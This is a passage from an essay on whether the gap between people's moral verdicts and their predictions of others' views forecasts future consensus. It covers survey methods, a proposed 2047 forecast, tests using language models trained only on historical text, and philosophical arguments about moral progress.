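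Colorado is another warning. In August 2024, 82% of the national sample said they would support a state law limiting the hunting season for wild carnivores. Three months later, Coloradans rejected a hunting ban, though it was much stricter than the law in the survey. Niemiec, who directed the national survey, reports that researchers who interviewed 314 Coloradans about the vote concluded that misleading arguments against "ballot box biology" had been powerful. Opponents of the ban would say they had good reason to leave wildlife management to biologists.

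If self-presentation produces the gap, the gap should also appear for other causes that sound admirable, and it does. Isenberg and Brauer found it for diversity, and *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* reports that Americans underestimate support for climate policies by nearly half. A gap that appears for every such cause is of little use in predicting which of them will gain consensus. In 1910, the rule would also have favoured the causes that sounded admirable then, which for many people included eugenics.

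People don't always present themselves as more virtuous, though. The Methodists in Schanck's village privately admitted to more permissive views than they expressed as church members. A positive gap is more informative when the verdict makes the speaker look worse, because the wish to look good would have reduced the gap.

Surprisingly popular verdicts can also conflict. In 2017, 97.5% of survey respondents agreed that eating animals is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to do about it. The researchers had expected between 88% and 97%. If the public also underestimated agreement, this verdict was surprisingly popular. A ban on animal farming may have been surprisingly popular too. If both were, the rule would predict that both become the consensus, even though a ban would take away most of the choice.

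### Ways to get more honest answers

Anonymity, the simplest remedy, keeps people from answering to impress an interviewer, but the 2017 and 2024 surveys had no interviewers. It also doesn't keep people from giving answers that let them think well of themselves.

A list experiment hides each person's answer from the researcher. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus "I support a ban on factory farming". If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 40% support the ban. If 49% say they support it when asked directly, the 9-point difference may be exaggeration.

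The method is less precise than a direct question. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in the number of statements they choose, the standard error is 6.3 points, compared with 1.6 for a direct question to all 1,000. Matching that precision would take about 16 times as many people. The method also can't identify who supports the ban, so a researcher can't compare the predictions of supporters and opponents.

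Researchers could also measure how large a gap self-presentation usually produces by asking for verdicts and predictions on other policies that independent judges think sound equally admirable. A gap of +18 points for a factory-farming ban would be unremarkable if the other policies had gaps of 15 to 25. This comparison needs no special format, but it depends on the judges' sense of what sounds admirable.

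### Bayesian truth serum

Prelec's truth serum, which he proposed in *Science* in 2004, pays people according to a score with two parts:

answer score = log(actual share giving your answer / geometric mean of the shares predicted for it)

prediction score = sum over all answers of actual share × log(your predicted share / actual share)

The first part is the score from Schoenegger's example of Locke and Astell. The second is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. Suppose that 60% of a large group support a ban and predict 50% support, while 40% oppose it and predict 30% support. The geometric mean prediction is 40.8% for support and 57.2% for opposition. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

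| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Answer score | log(60 / 40.8) = 0.387 | log(40 / 57.2) = −0.358 |
| Prediction score | −0.020 | −0.192 |
| Total | 0.367 | −0.550 |

An opponent would have scored higher by claiming to support the ban, but she doesn't know the result when she answers. She expects 70% of people to share her opposition, and she expects supporters to predict a lower figure. If she is right about both, the geometric mean prediction will be 63.3% for opposition and 35.0% for support. Answering honestly would then score log(70 / 63.3) = +0.10, while claiming to support the ban would score log(30 / 35.0) = −0.15. Under Prelec's assumptions, which include a shared prior and a large group, honesty gives each person the highest expected score as long as everyone else is honest.

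The serum does less to prevent flattering self-presentation than this suggests. A person who overestimates her own concern for animals will report it sincerely and still collect the reward. A small payment may also matter less than the pleasure of taking a stand. The most difficult case is a respondent who has read that people underestimate support for animal protection. He can expect the caring answer to be surprisingly common, so he may earn more by giving it whether or not he believes it.

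### A forecast to open in 2047

A useful forecast needs a question on which the gap rule and the majority rule may give different answers. Our World in Data's *Bans on factory farming and slaughterhouses* (2026) lists the exact wording of the Sentience Institute's questions, which 7,165 people answered in six surveys between 2017 and 2025. A new survey in 2027 could use the same wording and also ask respondents to predict how others will answer. The results in the table are invented.

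| Element | What the forecaster records in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Question | "I support a ban on the factory farming of animals", with a definition of factory farming |
| Prediction question | "Of every 100 US adults who give an opinion, how many will agree?" |
| Population | 3,000 randomly selected US adults |
| Result | 46% agree and the average prediction is 28%, so the gap is +18 points |
| Forecast | Support for a ban will be the later consensus |
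| Scoring date | October 2047, using the average of surveys completed in 2045, 2046 and 2047 |
| Threshold | At least 60% of adults with an opinion agree |
| Baselines | The majority rule (opponents stay ahead), no change (46%), and a straight line through the earlier surveys |

If support reaches 60% in 2047, the gap rule is right and the majority rule is wrong. If support is below 60%, the gap rule's forecast has failed, even if opinion has moved in the predicted direction, say to 55%. If support is 50% or lower, the majority rule has also done better than the gap rule. A separate straight-line forecast must be made in 2027. If it also predicts at least 60%, a success for the gap rule would not show that using the gap had improved the forecast.

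The forecaster should also record whether the gap is unusually large, which the same survey could test by including 19 other policies that sound equally admirable. If nothing distinguishes the ban from them, it has a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest gap. If the ban ranked tenth, the gap rule would still produce a forecast, but self-presentation would be enough to explain the gap.

Some outcomes would be hard to interpret unless the rules cover them. In 2017, 52.9% of respondents with an opinion said they would prefer to eat more meat grown from animal cells, and less food from animals, if the price were the same. If such meat replaces factory farming by 2047, people may support a ban because they would give up nothing. The forecast would still count as correct, since it was about opinion, but it would be poor evidence that supporters in 2027 had seen something others missed. The forecaster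 could also declare the result void if more than 30% of respondents have no opinion, which might happen if few people remember what a factory farm was.

Publishing the forecast could affect the result. Faunalytics' *Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices* already advises campaigners to emphasise that most of the public rejects standard farming methods, and a large measured gap would give them another argument. To avoid supplying that argument, the forecaster can keep the forecast private and publish only its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. Anyone who sees the forecast in 2047 can recompute the code to confirm that the text hasn't changed. The survey results would have to stay private too, which would withhold information that both campaigners and farmers could use.

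## Language models trained only on old text

Researchers can't score a forecast about 2047 for another two decades, but they could test the method now with a language model trained on nothing written after 1930. They could have the model give a moral verdict and predict the verdicts of people in 1930, then check the results against ninety years of polls. The hard part is keeping information from after 1930 out of the model.

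### Present-day models told to forget

The easiest method is to tell an ordinary model that the year is 1930 and that it may use only what people knew then. But the model's training data covers the decades that followed, so apparent foresight may be recall. This problem, known as lookahead bias, is a form of contamination. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe it as memorised hindsight.

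Telling a model to forget what happened after a given date doesn't work reliably. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Gao and colleagues, *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, found that models still used later knowledge after such an instruction, especially when that knowledge was only causally related to the question. For example, a model told that it is 1930 might never mention Nazi Germany, but its answer to a question about compulsory sterilisation could still reflect what happened there.

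Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, developed a way to measure how much of a model's reasoning depends on later knowledge:

1. A language model splits the explanation of a forecast into single claims.
2. For each claim, the method looks for the earliest date at which the public could have known it. The claim is a leak if that date falls after the pretend date.
3. The forecasting model runs again with different subsets of the claims. The average change in the forecast when a claim joins a subset is the claim's Shapley value, φ, a measure from game theory.
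4. The leakage rate is the share of the total influence that belongs to leaked claims:

leakage rate = sum of |φ| over leaked claims / sum of |φ| over all claims

Three models were told to reason as of an earlier date and then answered 1,942 yes-or-no questions about events that their training text could have covered. The leakage rate was 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. On 827 questions about events too recent for any of the models to have read about, the rate was 0.6% or less.

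These averages combine tasks with very different results. In one task, Qwen3.5-35B ranked company shares by their returns in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, as if the date were 1 December 2019. The leakage rate was 26%, and when the model had to review its own reasoning for leaks, its ranking score fell from 0.704 to 0.602. Random rankings would score 0.5 on average, so about half of its apparent skill disappeared. On Supreme Court cases, the same review barely changed the score (0.815 to 0.813), because the precedents and arguments were available before each ruling. Predicting moral opinion thirty years ahead seems more like predicting share returns before a pandemic than predicting the ruling in a case that lawyers have already argued, so hindsight could account for much of a model's success.

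Letting the models search the web made the leaks worse, even with a filter that excluded pages dated after the pretend date, because many pages have the wrong date or were edited later.

### Later values without later facts

Moral questions are harder still, because later values can shape an answer that contains no later fact. Suppose a model told that it is 2003 predicts that most Americans will favour same-sex marriage in 2013. Its explanation contains three claims, with invented weights:

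| Claim | Influence on the forecast | Could people have known or said it in 2003? |
|---|---|---|
| Young adults are more supportive than old people | 0.10 | Yes |
| Massachusetts issued marriage licences to same-sex couples in May 2004 | 0.15 | No |
| Refusing to let these couples marry is unfair | 0.25 | Yes |

The leakage rate is 0.15 / 0.50 = 30%. If the model leaves out Massachusetts, the rate drops to zero. But the third claim may have so much influence only because the model was trained on twenty years of later text that presents it as persuasive. Checking when the claim first appeared would not reveal this problem, because many people were already making it in 2003.

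This kind of contamination also produces the pattern that would count as evidence of foresight. A present-day model told that it is 1790 may condemn slavery because of its modern training, and predict that nearly everyone else accepts it because people now picture 1790 that way. The researcher would record a dissenting verdict that later became the consensus. If this happened for every famous reform, the model would have an excellent record without any foresight.

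Some evidence suggests that models exaggerate the past in this way. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Many of them ask a model to write like a particular kind of author, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra imitates period style so well that a program for dating text usually places its writing within four years of the target date. Yet recent models tend to caricature whatever differs from present norms, for example by making female characters exaggeratedly pious. A model that did the same in its meta-predictions would overestimate support for the old norm and make the gap too large.

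The models can partly correct themselves. When Underwood and colleagues showed reasoning models one of their own failed answers beside an authentic one, the models chose the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time. The researchers suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from this kind of reflection instead of from withholding later knowledge from models. That might be enough for a classroom chatbot, but it would not help with the gap test, because a model that imitates the writing of 1930 perfectly may still contain information about which side won.

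### Models that never read the later text

The alternative is to train a model from scratch on only old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to that date are out of copyright in the United States.

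Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM from text published between 1700 and 1913. A team of economic historians made Ranke-4B, a family of models with several training cutoff dates. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, October 2026) describes the newest model in the table, which covers classical Chinese.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | London texts from 1800 onwards | 1875 |
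| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | Victorian British texts | 1899 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | English texts | 1900 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens of English | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | several, from 1913 to 1946 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English | end of 1930 |
| Lüshi-1840 | 0.98 billion | 1.28 billion Chinese characters | 1840 |

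In April 2026, Levine and colleagues said they were training a larger talkie and hoped to release it that summer. Later that year, Yakura and colleagues still counted the 13-billion-parameter version among the largest models of its kind.

The cutoffs do affect what the models have learned. Levine and colleagues measured the probability talkie gave to the words in short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. The probability was lower for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues found a similar drop in several historical models, but not in the modern model Llama 3.1, whose training data presumably covered all the events.

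Historical training also helps a model to recognise authentic period writing. Levine and colleagues made a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and amount of computation but trained on web pages. Underwood and colleagues tested how often each model gave the authentic answer the highest probability among several candidates. On questions with a missing phrase or sentence, talkie succeeded 39.5% of the time and the twin 18.2%. On questions that required writing new passages, the version of talkie trained for conversation did worse than GPT-5.6, scoring 32.9 against 71.7 on a scale where authentic answers average about 90.

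The available cutoffs limit which historical cases these models could test. None of the models in the table has a cutoff before the abolition campaign of 1792, and a model that did would have far less text to learn from, since most of TypewriterLM's text comes from the nineteenth century. Segregation is more promising because a 1946 cutoff is close to the date of the first national surveys of white opinion. For same-sex marriage, Luo and colleagues mention families of models built for financial forecasting, with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024 and up to 4 billion parameters. A model with a 2003 cutoff could estimate how much public support for same-sex marriage Americans would have expected at the time, which pollsters apparently didn't ask them.

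### How later text gets in

A cutoff date is reliable only if the documents are dated correctly. Library catalogues often list a journal under the year of its first issue, so a volume from the 1960s can pass as a publication from before 1913. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaked answers, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and one about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to misdated volumes of this kind. The second leak is a serious problem for anybody who wants to ask a 1913 model about racial segregation.

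The Chinese books that Liu used had no publication dates. The first dating method assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines, which confused the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, with the Liang dynasty of 502–557. When Liu gave the resulting model the names of emperors' reigns up to 1840, it produced the name of the next reign.

Old works can also contain newer writing, such as the introductions and footnotes by later editors that Levine and colleagues mention. Even after cleaning the data, Liu found a medical classic with 2,741 notes written by an editor in 1924. The maker of another Chinese model, whose training text was supposed to predate 1424, found eighteenth-century editorial text in 19% of its documents.

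Errors in text recognition, which turns scanned pages into digital text, also weaken these models. Conventional software misreads so many words that a model trained on its output reaches only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to about 70%. Modern systems based on language models are more accurate, but Levine and colleagues rejected them for talkie after finding that they sometimes insert modern facts into old pages.

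The filter for anachronistic documents missed some. An earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion parameters, correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws from his New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Such leaks seem rare. Luo and colleagues asked several historical models about 1,744 events and had a modern model grade the answers. The conversational version of talkie gave correct information about 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. For one version of TypewriterLM, the figures were 20.3% and 0.6%. TypewriterLM recalled much less from before its cutoff, so a fairer comparison divides each model's second figure by its first. This gives 1.7% for talkie and 3.0% for TypewriterLM, a rough estimate of how much of later history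 each model's training data covered. These percentages are based on only about nine and seven leaked answers, so the difference between the models means little.

The measurement covers only events. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that social values from after 1913 may also have leaked, and that this is hard to detect because someone would have to elicit particular answers and judge them.

A model's knowledge can also end before its official cutoff. Liu measured the ratio of Lüshi-1840's surprise at events in later Chinese annals to a modern model's. It rose from 0.88 for the 1770s to 1.04 for the 1820s and 1.31 for the 1850s. The rise is gradual partly because the court chronicles that make up much of the later training text stop in 1820. A researcher who treated 1840 as the model's present would be asking about a public that its training text hardly covers.

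### Lessons from a modern teacher

A model trained only on old text continues whatever passage it receives. To make it answer questions, developers add post-training, a further round of training on examples and feedback. Levine and colleagues did this for talkie in three stages. They first trained it on questions and answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar old books. Next, they trained it to produce more of the kind of answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model, judged better. Finally, they trained it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6, another modern model.

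Levine and colleagues accept that feedback from a modern model inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. The smaller version started answering in listicles. Any effect on moral verdicts would be harder to see. If Claude gave higher marks to answers that sounded considerate by present standards, talkie would have learned to give more of them without learning any later facts.

TypewriterLM's developers were stricter, allowing each answer in their training examples to use only words from a passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this". But Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and a modern model helped select the answers. Present-day preferences could therefore still influence which old text TypewriterLM learned to imitate.

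ProgressGym, the 2024 framework whose prediction score was discussed at the start, has a deeper problem, because its historical models are versions of Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text. Even the thirteenth-century model is Llama 3 with some additional training on medieval text. Qiu and colleagues then taught the models to follow instructions, using conversations that GPT-4 helped to select as timeless and free of moral preferences.

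Underwood and colleagues' results suggest that training a model further on old text can change its style more than its knowledge, so a model that sounds convincingly historical may still have later facts and values. After they trained GPT-4.1 this way, its score for sounding like authentic historical prose rose from 11.9 to 88.4, while its score for filling in missing phrases and sentences fell from 65.6 to 38.9.

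### Twelve moral questions for talkie

Yakura and colleagues used talkie to answer moral questions in an experiment on how people see the past. They turned old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as "The death penalty for a person who has committed murder is", and talkie completed each with a verdict and a reason. Its completion for the death penalty described murder as "so dreadful that it cannot be too severely punished".

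The twelve questions covered married women's paid work, contraception, the death penalty, hitting children, euthanasia, abortion, interracial marriage, premarital sex, homosexual relations, women in high office, gun permits and openly homosexual teachers. The researchers drew 25 answers per question from talkie and from the modern model GPT-5.5. For the experiment they chose one answer per question from each model, usually on the most common side among that model's answers. The two models' answers were on opposite sides for ten of the twelve questions.

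The figure of ten may overstate how much the two models disagree about morality in general. Four of the questions came from the General Social Survey, where the researchers had looked for the questions on which opinion had changed most. They also made GPT-5.5 pick one of two options, because 94 of its 300 answers in an earlier round were comments on the question instead of positions on it.

Eight questions came from old Gallup polls, and talkie's verdict matched the majority in the oldest available poll on five of them. Random guessing would match at least five of eight about 36% of the time. Without abortion, where the 1962 poll asked about particular circumstances, the result is five of seven. The polls date from 1936 to 1969, so some disagreement could reflect real changes in opinion after 1930. Because no polls from 1930 exist, Yakura and colleagues treat the comparison as a check on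 whether talkie sounds right for its period.

The experiment did involve predictions, but not the kind that the gap requires. The 240 participants, all living in Britain or the United States today, predicted how their assigned model would complete four of the sentences. Nobody asked talkie how other people in 1930 would complete them. The study therefore produced verdicts without meta-predictions, and no gap can come from it. (Its main finding was that talking to talkie made people think less highly of the morals of a century ago.)

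Yakura and colleagues set out four requirements for experiments with historical models, and they apply equally well to the gap test:

- Historical grounding. Researchers should say which texts the model learned from and check its verdicts against evidence from the period.
- Temporal integrity. The cutoff must hold for the whole system, including any prompts, search tools and safety filters.
- Interaction specification. Researchers should record how they worded the questions and selected the answers, because these choices can create the contrast that a study then reports as a finding.
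- Comparative attribution. A historical model differs from a modern one in size, style and ability as well as in its cutoff, so the cutoff alone may not explain a difference between them.

Their own paper is unclear on the second requirement. One appendix describes the version of talkie they used as instruction-tuned, meaning it had been post-trained, but another describes it as not instruction-tuned. If it was instruction-tuned, Claude may have influenced the verdicts that the study presents as those of 1930.

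### A protocol for the gap test

A researcher could adapt this method to collect both halves of the gap.

1. Choose moral questions from early polls without looking at how opinion later moved. Yakura and colleagues found 41 questions that passed their screening, though the way they searched the General Social Survey makes those items unsuitable.
2. Sample verdicts. Give the model an unfinished sentence, take its one-word judgment, and repeat this 20 times for each of ten wordings.
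3. In separate sessions, ask what other people think, for example "Of every hundred men and women in this country, how many would call this wrong?"
4. Probe for leaks on the subject of each question, and exclude questions where the model shows later knowledge.
5. Put the same questions to the modern twin, with an instruction to answer as of the historical model's cutoff.
6. Score the predictions against the earliest polls and the verdicts against the later consensus.

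The wording of step 3 matters for the same reason as the wording of the 1968 segregation survey. If the researcher asks whether most people would call something wrong, the model could answer yes in 90% of samples even if it predicts that only a narrow majority would. If a small model handles percentages badly, the researcher can ask whether more than a quarter, more than half and more than three quarters of people would agree.

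Step 2 uses ten wordings because small changes can alter how the model interprets the question. Yakura and colleagues found that talkie took "For a woman to end a pregnancy" to mean childbirth, so they had to add "deliberately". They also had to ask for the verdict and the reason separately, since the model repeated its verdict as the reason when they continued the sentence with "because".

Extra samples can't make up for too few wordings. Suppose the model is asked in 10 different wordings whether a married woman's paid job is acceptable, and 128 of 200 sampled answers are yes. Treating the samples as independent gives 64% with a standard error of 3.4 points. But if the share varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error is 25 / √10 = 7.9 points. If the model also predicts that only 30 in 100 people would call the job acceptable, the verdict is dissenting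 by a comfortable margin, but a closer result could easily depend on the choice of wordings.

For step 4, the researcher could ask a 1930 model about the factory work that women did during the Second World War, or measure the probability it assigns to descriptions of that work. If an answer contains information from after 1930, searching the training text may identify the document it came from, as it did for TypewriterLM.

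Leaked values need a different check because they leave no such trace. Text from the present should push a model towards present opinion, so the most useful questions are those on which the consensus at the scoring date differs from today's. For example, most Americans polled in 1937 approved of compulsory sterilisation. A model trained on text up to 1930 and scored against 1937 opinion would be marked correct for approving too, but leaked modern text would make that answer less likely.

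Models with different cutoff dates would also help. Liu trained three small models with the same design on texts that ended at different dates. Adding later court records reduced the models' relative surprise at events after 1840 from 1.33 to 1.16, and the two surprise curves separated in the 1820s, when the added records begin. A researcher could compare moral verdicts in the same way. If a model with a 1930 cutoff dissented but one with a 1913 cutoff did not, the researcher could look for the source of the dissent in the added text.

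The modern twin shows how high a score hindsight can produce. If the twin's dissents match the later consensus on 90% of questions and the historical model's do on 85%, the researcher should suspect a leak before concluding that the historical model has foresight. If the historical model scores 60%, a leak is less likely, but the result may not beat the simpler baselines. Yakura and colleagues recommend the twin as a closer comparison than GPT-5.5 because it matches talkie in design and training budget. However, the twin learned from web pages and talkie from printed works, and these sources differ in much more than their dates.

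Step 6 checks the model's predictions directly, which is rarely possible for predictions made by people in the past. Gallup found 59% support for the death penalty in December 1936. If talkie predicted 90%, it would be far off, and its other predictions would deserve less trust.

### Are many samples from one model a crowd?

Every sample from talkie draws on the same parameters and the same texts, so taking more samples only gives a more precise estimate of what that one model tends to answer. The protocol therefore counts the model as a single judge, however many samples are taken, and that judge may or may not dissent.

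Someone could object that many people wrote the texts. If 30% of the writers who discussed a practice condemned it, the model might condemn it in about 30% of samples, which would then resemble a poll of those writers. Its meta-prediction would come from what the same writers said about public opinion. On this view, the model offers a rough way to measure the gap between the writers' own verdicts and their accounts of public opinion in the historical record.

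The model's verdicts and its predictions may refer to different populations. Suppose 40% of published authors condemned a practice, compared with 15% of the public, and the authors correctly reported the public's view. The model would condemn the practice in 40% of samples and predict 15% condemnation, giving a gap of +25 points even though nobody was mistaken. To avoid this, the researcher would have to ask the model what *authors* thought, or find a way to sample verdicts from the public.

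One way to try the second option is to assign the model different roles, such as a Scottish miner or a shopkeeper's wife in Ohio, in proportion to their numbers in the census. Such descriptions do guide a capable model. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the wrong historical context for each question, its scores fell by 6 to 14 points. But talkie is much less capable, and miners published little, so its miner would mostly reflect what other people wrote about miners. The problem would be even worse for enslaved people. Underwood and colleagues warn that published writing disproportionately represents elite experience.

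### Does the model have a verdict of its own?

A sceptic could go further and argue that the model's "own verdict" is just an average of the views of writers whose work survived, rather than the verdict of a single judge. Yakura and colleagues come close to this when they describe a historical model as an extension of what people wrote and preserved. The average also gives more weight to periods from which more text survives. If condemnation of a practice rises by one point a year, and the typical text in the training data is 30 years old, the model will understate current condemnation by about 30 points.

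If a researcher combined real verdicts with a model's predictions, the lag in the model's training text would create a false gap. A 1936 poll might find 50% condemnation while the model, trained on old books, predicts 20%. The gap of +30 points would be perception lag, but it would come from the books rather than from the people Gallup interviewed. Using the model for both the verdict and the prediction removes some of this error, since its verdict would be out of date too.

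An average of authors' opinions could still help with prediction if authors changed their minds before the public did, but a researcher could do just as well by counting those opinions directly. For example, TypewriterLM's training text includes parliamentary debates. If two-thirds of the speakers on a question supported reform, and the model supports it in about two-thirds of samples, the model provides no information beyond the count.

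A better sign of independent judgment would be a verdict that the model could not have copied. Levine and colleagues cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. A researcher could test moral judgment in a similar way by removing every argument about one practice from the training text and seeing what the model concludes about it from its views on other practices. Deleting the right passages would be difficult. Yakura and colleagues consider training a model on a version of the 1930s and 1940s without the Second World War, and point out that researchers would have to construct the text because nearly everything written at the time refers to the war.

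The conversations in their experiment suggest an easier test. Participants often noticed that talkie's answers supported equality in the abstract but included judgments of particular groups that seemed to contradict it. We would expect this from a model that reproduces different authors on different subjects, though many people in 1930 also held both opinions. A researcher could point out the conflict, using only the words of pre-1931 authors, and record whether talkie's later answers drop the principle or the judgment. The test would also need to include conflicts over authority, religious duty and tradition, so that appeals to equality are not the only ones that could change talkie's verdicts.

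## Can a later consensus count as the correct answer?

A researcher who scores talkie, or a crowd of people, against later polls is using those polls as an answer key. If she only wants to forecast opinion, they are the right key. If she wants to use the gap as evidence about right and wrong, she needs a longer argument:

1. Under certain conditions, moral opinion tends to move towards the correct verdict.
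2. The historical cases met those conditions.
3. The gap predicted where opinion went.
4. What held in those cases also holds for questions that are still open.

If all four claims are true, a positive gap on an open question is evidence that the verdict is correct. A simple formula shows how much depends on the first claim. Take questions with two possible verdicts, exactly one of them correct. Let q be the chance that the gap rule predicts which verdict wins, and r the chance that the winning verdict is the correct one. If the rule's mistakes have nothing to do with which verdict is correct:

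chance that the rule selects the correct verdict = q × r + (1 − q) × (1 − r)

The second half of the formula covers questions on which the rule picks the losing verdict and that verdict was correct all along.

| Chance that the winning verdict is correct (r) | If the rule predicts the winner 70% of the time | If it predicts the winner 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
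| 60% | 54% | 58% |
| 75% | 60% | 70% |
| 90% | 66% | 82% |

When r is 50%, even a perfect forecast of opinion is no evidence about morality. The top row applies to people who think that modern opinion has mostly moved away from the truth, as many religious traditionalists do on sex and marriage. On their view, a rule that forecasts opinion more accurately gives wrong moral verdicts more often.

The formula leaves out hidden knowledge, which could make the gap point to the correct verdict whether or not that verdict ever becomes the consensus. A later poll can't show whether anyone had such knowledge.

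### Huemer's case for convergence

The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that moral opinion has been moving towards the truth for centuries. He is a moral realist and thinks the true values are liberal ones. By "liberal" he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. It isn't the programme of any political party.

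Huemer's evidence covers war, murder, torture, slavery, women's suffrage, segregation, democracy and empire. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, and about half are now. He doubts that chance produced these changes because the changes on different issues fit a single coherent outlook, have gone in the same direction for centuries, and have reached nearly every society.

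He also rejects biological explanations, because white Americans gave up open support for segregation within a few decades, much too fast for genes to spread. He thinks separate explanations for each country fail too. The Civil War explains why slavery ended in the United States, but it would be a strange coincidence if every other country had also ended it for some local reason.

In his own explanation, Huemer compares ethics with science. The ancient Egyptians and the Iroquois told different stories about the origin of the land, yet astronomers in Egypt and Japan now agree about how the Earth formed. If people can grasp moral truths, however slowly, moral opinion should converge in the same way. Liberal beliefs also go against the biases we would expect from culture and evolution, such as the belief that one's own group is superior, so he thinks they come from reflection.

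The trend is less uniform than Huemer makes it sound. He finds it hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way, but American support for the death penalty nearly doubled between 1966 and 1994. A reader commenting on Holden Karnofsky's post *Moral progress vs the simple passage of time* says that tolerance of marriage between cousins has also declined over roughly the past century. The comparison with science also has a weak point, because astronomers can point to the observations that changed their minds, whereas Huemer relies on moral intuition, and his opponents doubt that intuition detects anything.

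### Social explanations of the same trend

The philosopher Jeroen Hopster accepts that there has been a broad liberal trend, though he thinks it is less robust than Huemer does. He explains it without appealing to moral truths, mainly arguing that the changes were not independent. Slavery was often a racist institution, so the campaigns against slavery and racism overlapped. Movements for racial and sexual equality in the United States influenced each other through their appeals to rights. Governments also influenced one another by example, negotiation and force. They adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 after bargaining over it at the United Nations, with the Second World War still fresh in memory.

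Many societies also became richer, healthier and better educated in the same period. These changes may have made violence less attractive, and the growth of wage labour offered an alternative to slavery. Hopster adds that people facing similar problems of living together may settle on similar rules, just as different peoples have invented similar tools.

Huemer challenges opponents of realism to explain where new moral insights come from. Hopster answers that people try to be consistent. Someone who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat has to find a relevant difference between the two or change one of her opinions. Over generations, arguments like this can extend concern to new groups without anyone perceiving a moral truth. But they don't fix the direction of change, because the same person could also become consistent by tolerating dog fighting.

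Hopster also thinks the timing of abolition counts against Huemer's view. People had argued against slavery long before the campaigns succeeded, so if recognising a moral truth ended slavery, the delay needs explaining. A realist could reply that people can recognise a moral truth without being willing to make the sacrifices it requires. Patrick Henry, for example, could not justify slavery but kept his slaves.

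The economist Robin Hanson explains moral change mainly by wealth. In *Testing Moral Progress* (Overcoming Bias), he reports that one of the two main factors on which nations' values differ is strongly correlated with national wealth. Countries score higher on this factor as they grow richer, and unusual jumps in wealth come with unusual jumps in values. Within a country, however, people who hold these values more strongly are not richer on average, so wealth would have to affect values through the society as a whole. Hanson also questions whether opinion has converged, meaning that countries disagree less than they used to. He sees clear evidence only that opinion has changed.

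The later verdicts may still be right. Wealth might free people to notice suffering they once had to ignore, or let them forget truths that hardship had taught them. But if social causes can explain the trend, a researcher can't infer from the trend alone whether r is 90% or 30%.

### Judging a change by how it came about

Some philosophers judge a change in moral opinion by how it happened instead of where it ended up. Philip Kitcher, in *The Ethical Project* (2011), treats ethics as a social technology that people first developed to repair failures of altruism. A change is progress if the new rules do that job better. He counts a moral claim as true if people would adopt it through progressive changes and keep it through further ones. In later work, he describes the best procedure for making such changes as a conversation that includes everyone a practice affects, uses the best available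 information, and requires the participants to engage with one another's point of view. On this account, a lasting consensus comes close to what "correct" means if people reached it in the right way. A consensus among slaveholders would not qualify, however long it lasted, because it excluded the people they enslaved.

Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, are more specific about the conditions. Judgments about moral progress are more reliable when people:

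- have good factual information, including information about the consequences of following the norms in question
- can deliberate without excluding other points of view
- know how norms have changed before and what the alternatives are
- have safeguards against predictable sources of bias.

Buchanan and Powell regard inequality as one of the strongest sources of bias. They describe a letter, quoted by Alexis de Tocqueville, in which a French aristocrat writes tenderly to her daughter about family matters, then mentions in passing that a local tax protest has ended with its leader broken on the wheel and thirteen others hanged. She approves of the punishment as a fine example. She was evidently capable of affection, but her social position kept her from extending it to her neighbours.

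They also hold that a welcome change is moral progress in the strong sense only if people's moral capacities, or their use of them, have improved. A consensus against factory farming might fail this test if it formed only after cultured meat had replaced factory farming. *Moral Teleology* likewise explains moral progress through cultural evolution and argues that realism can't account for it, so someone can believe in moral progress without accepting Huemer's view.

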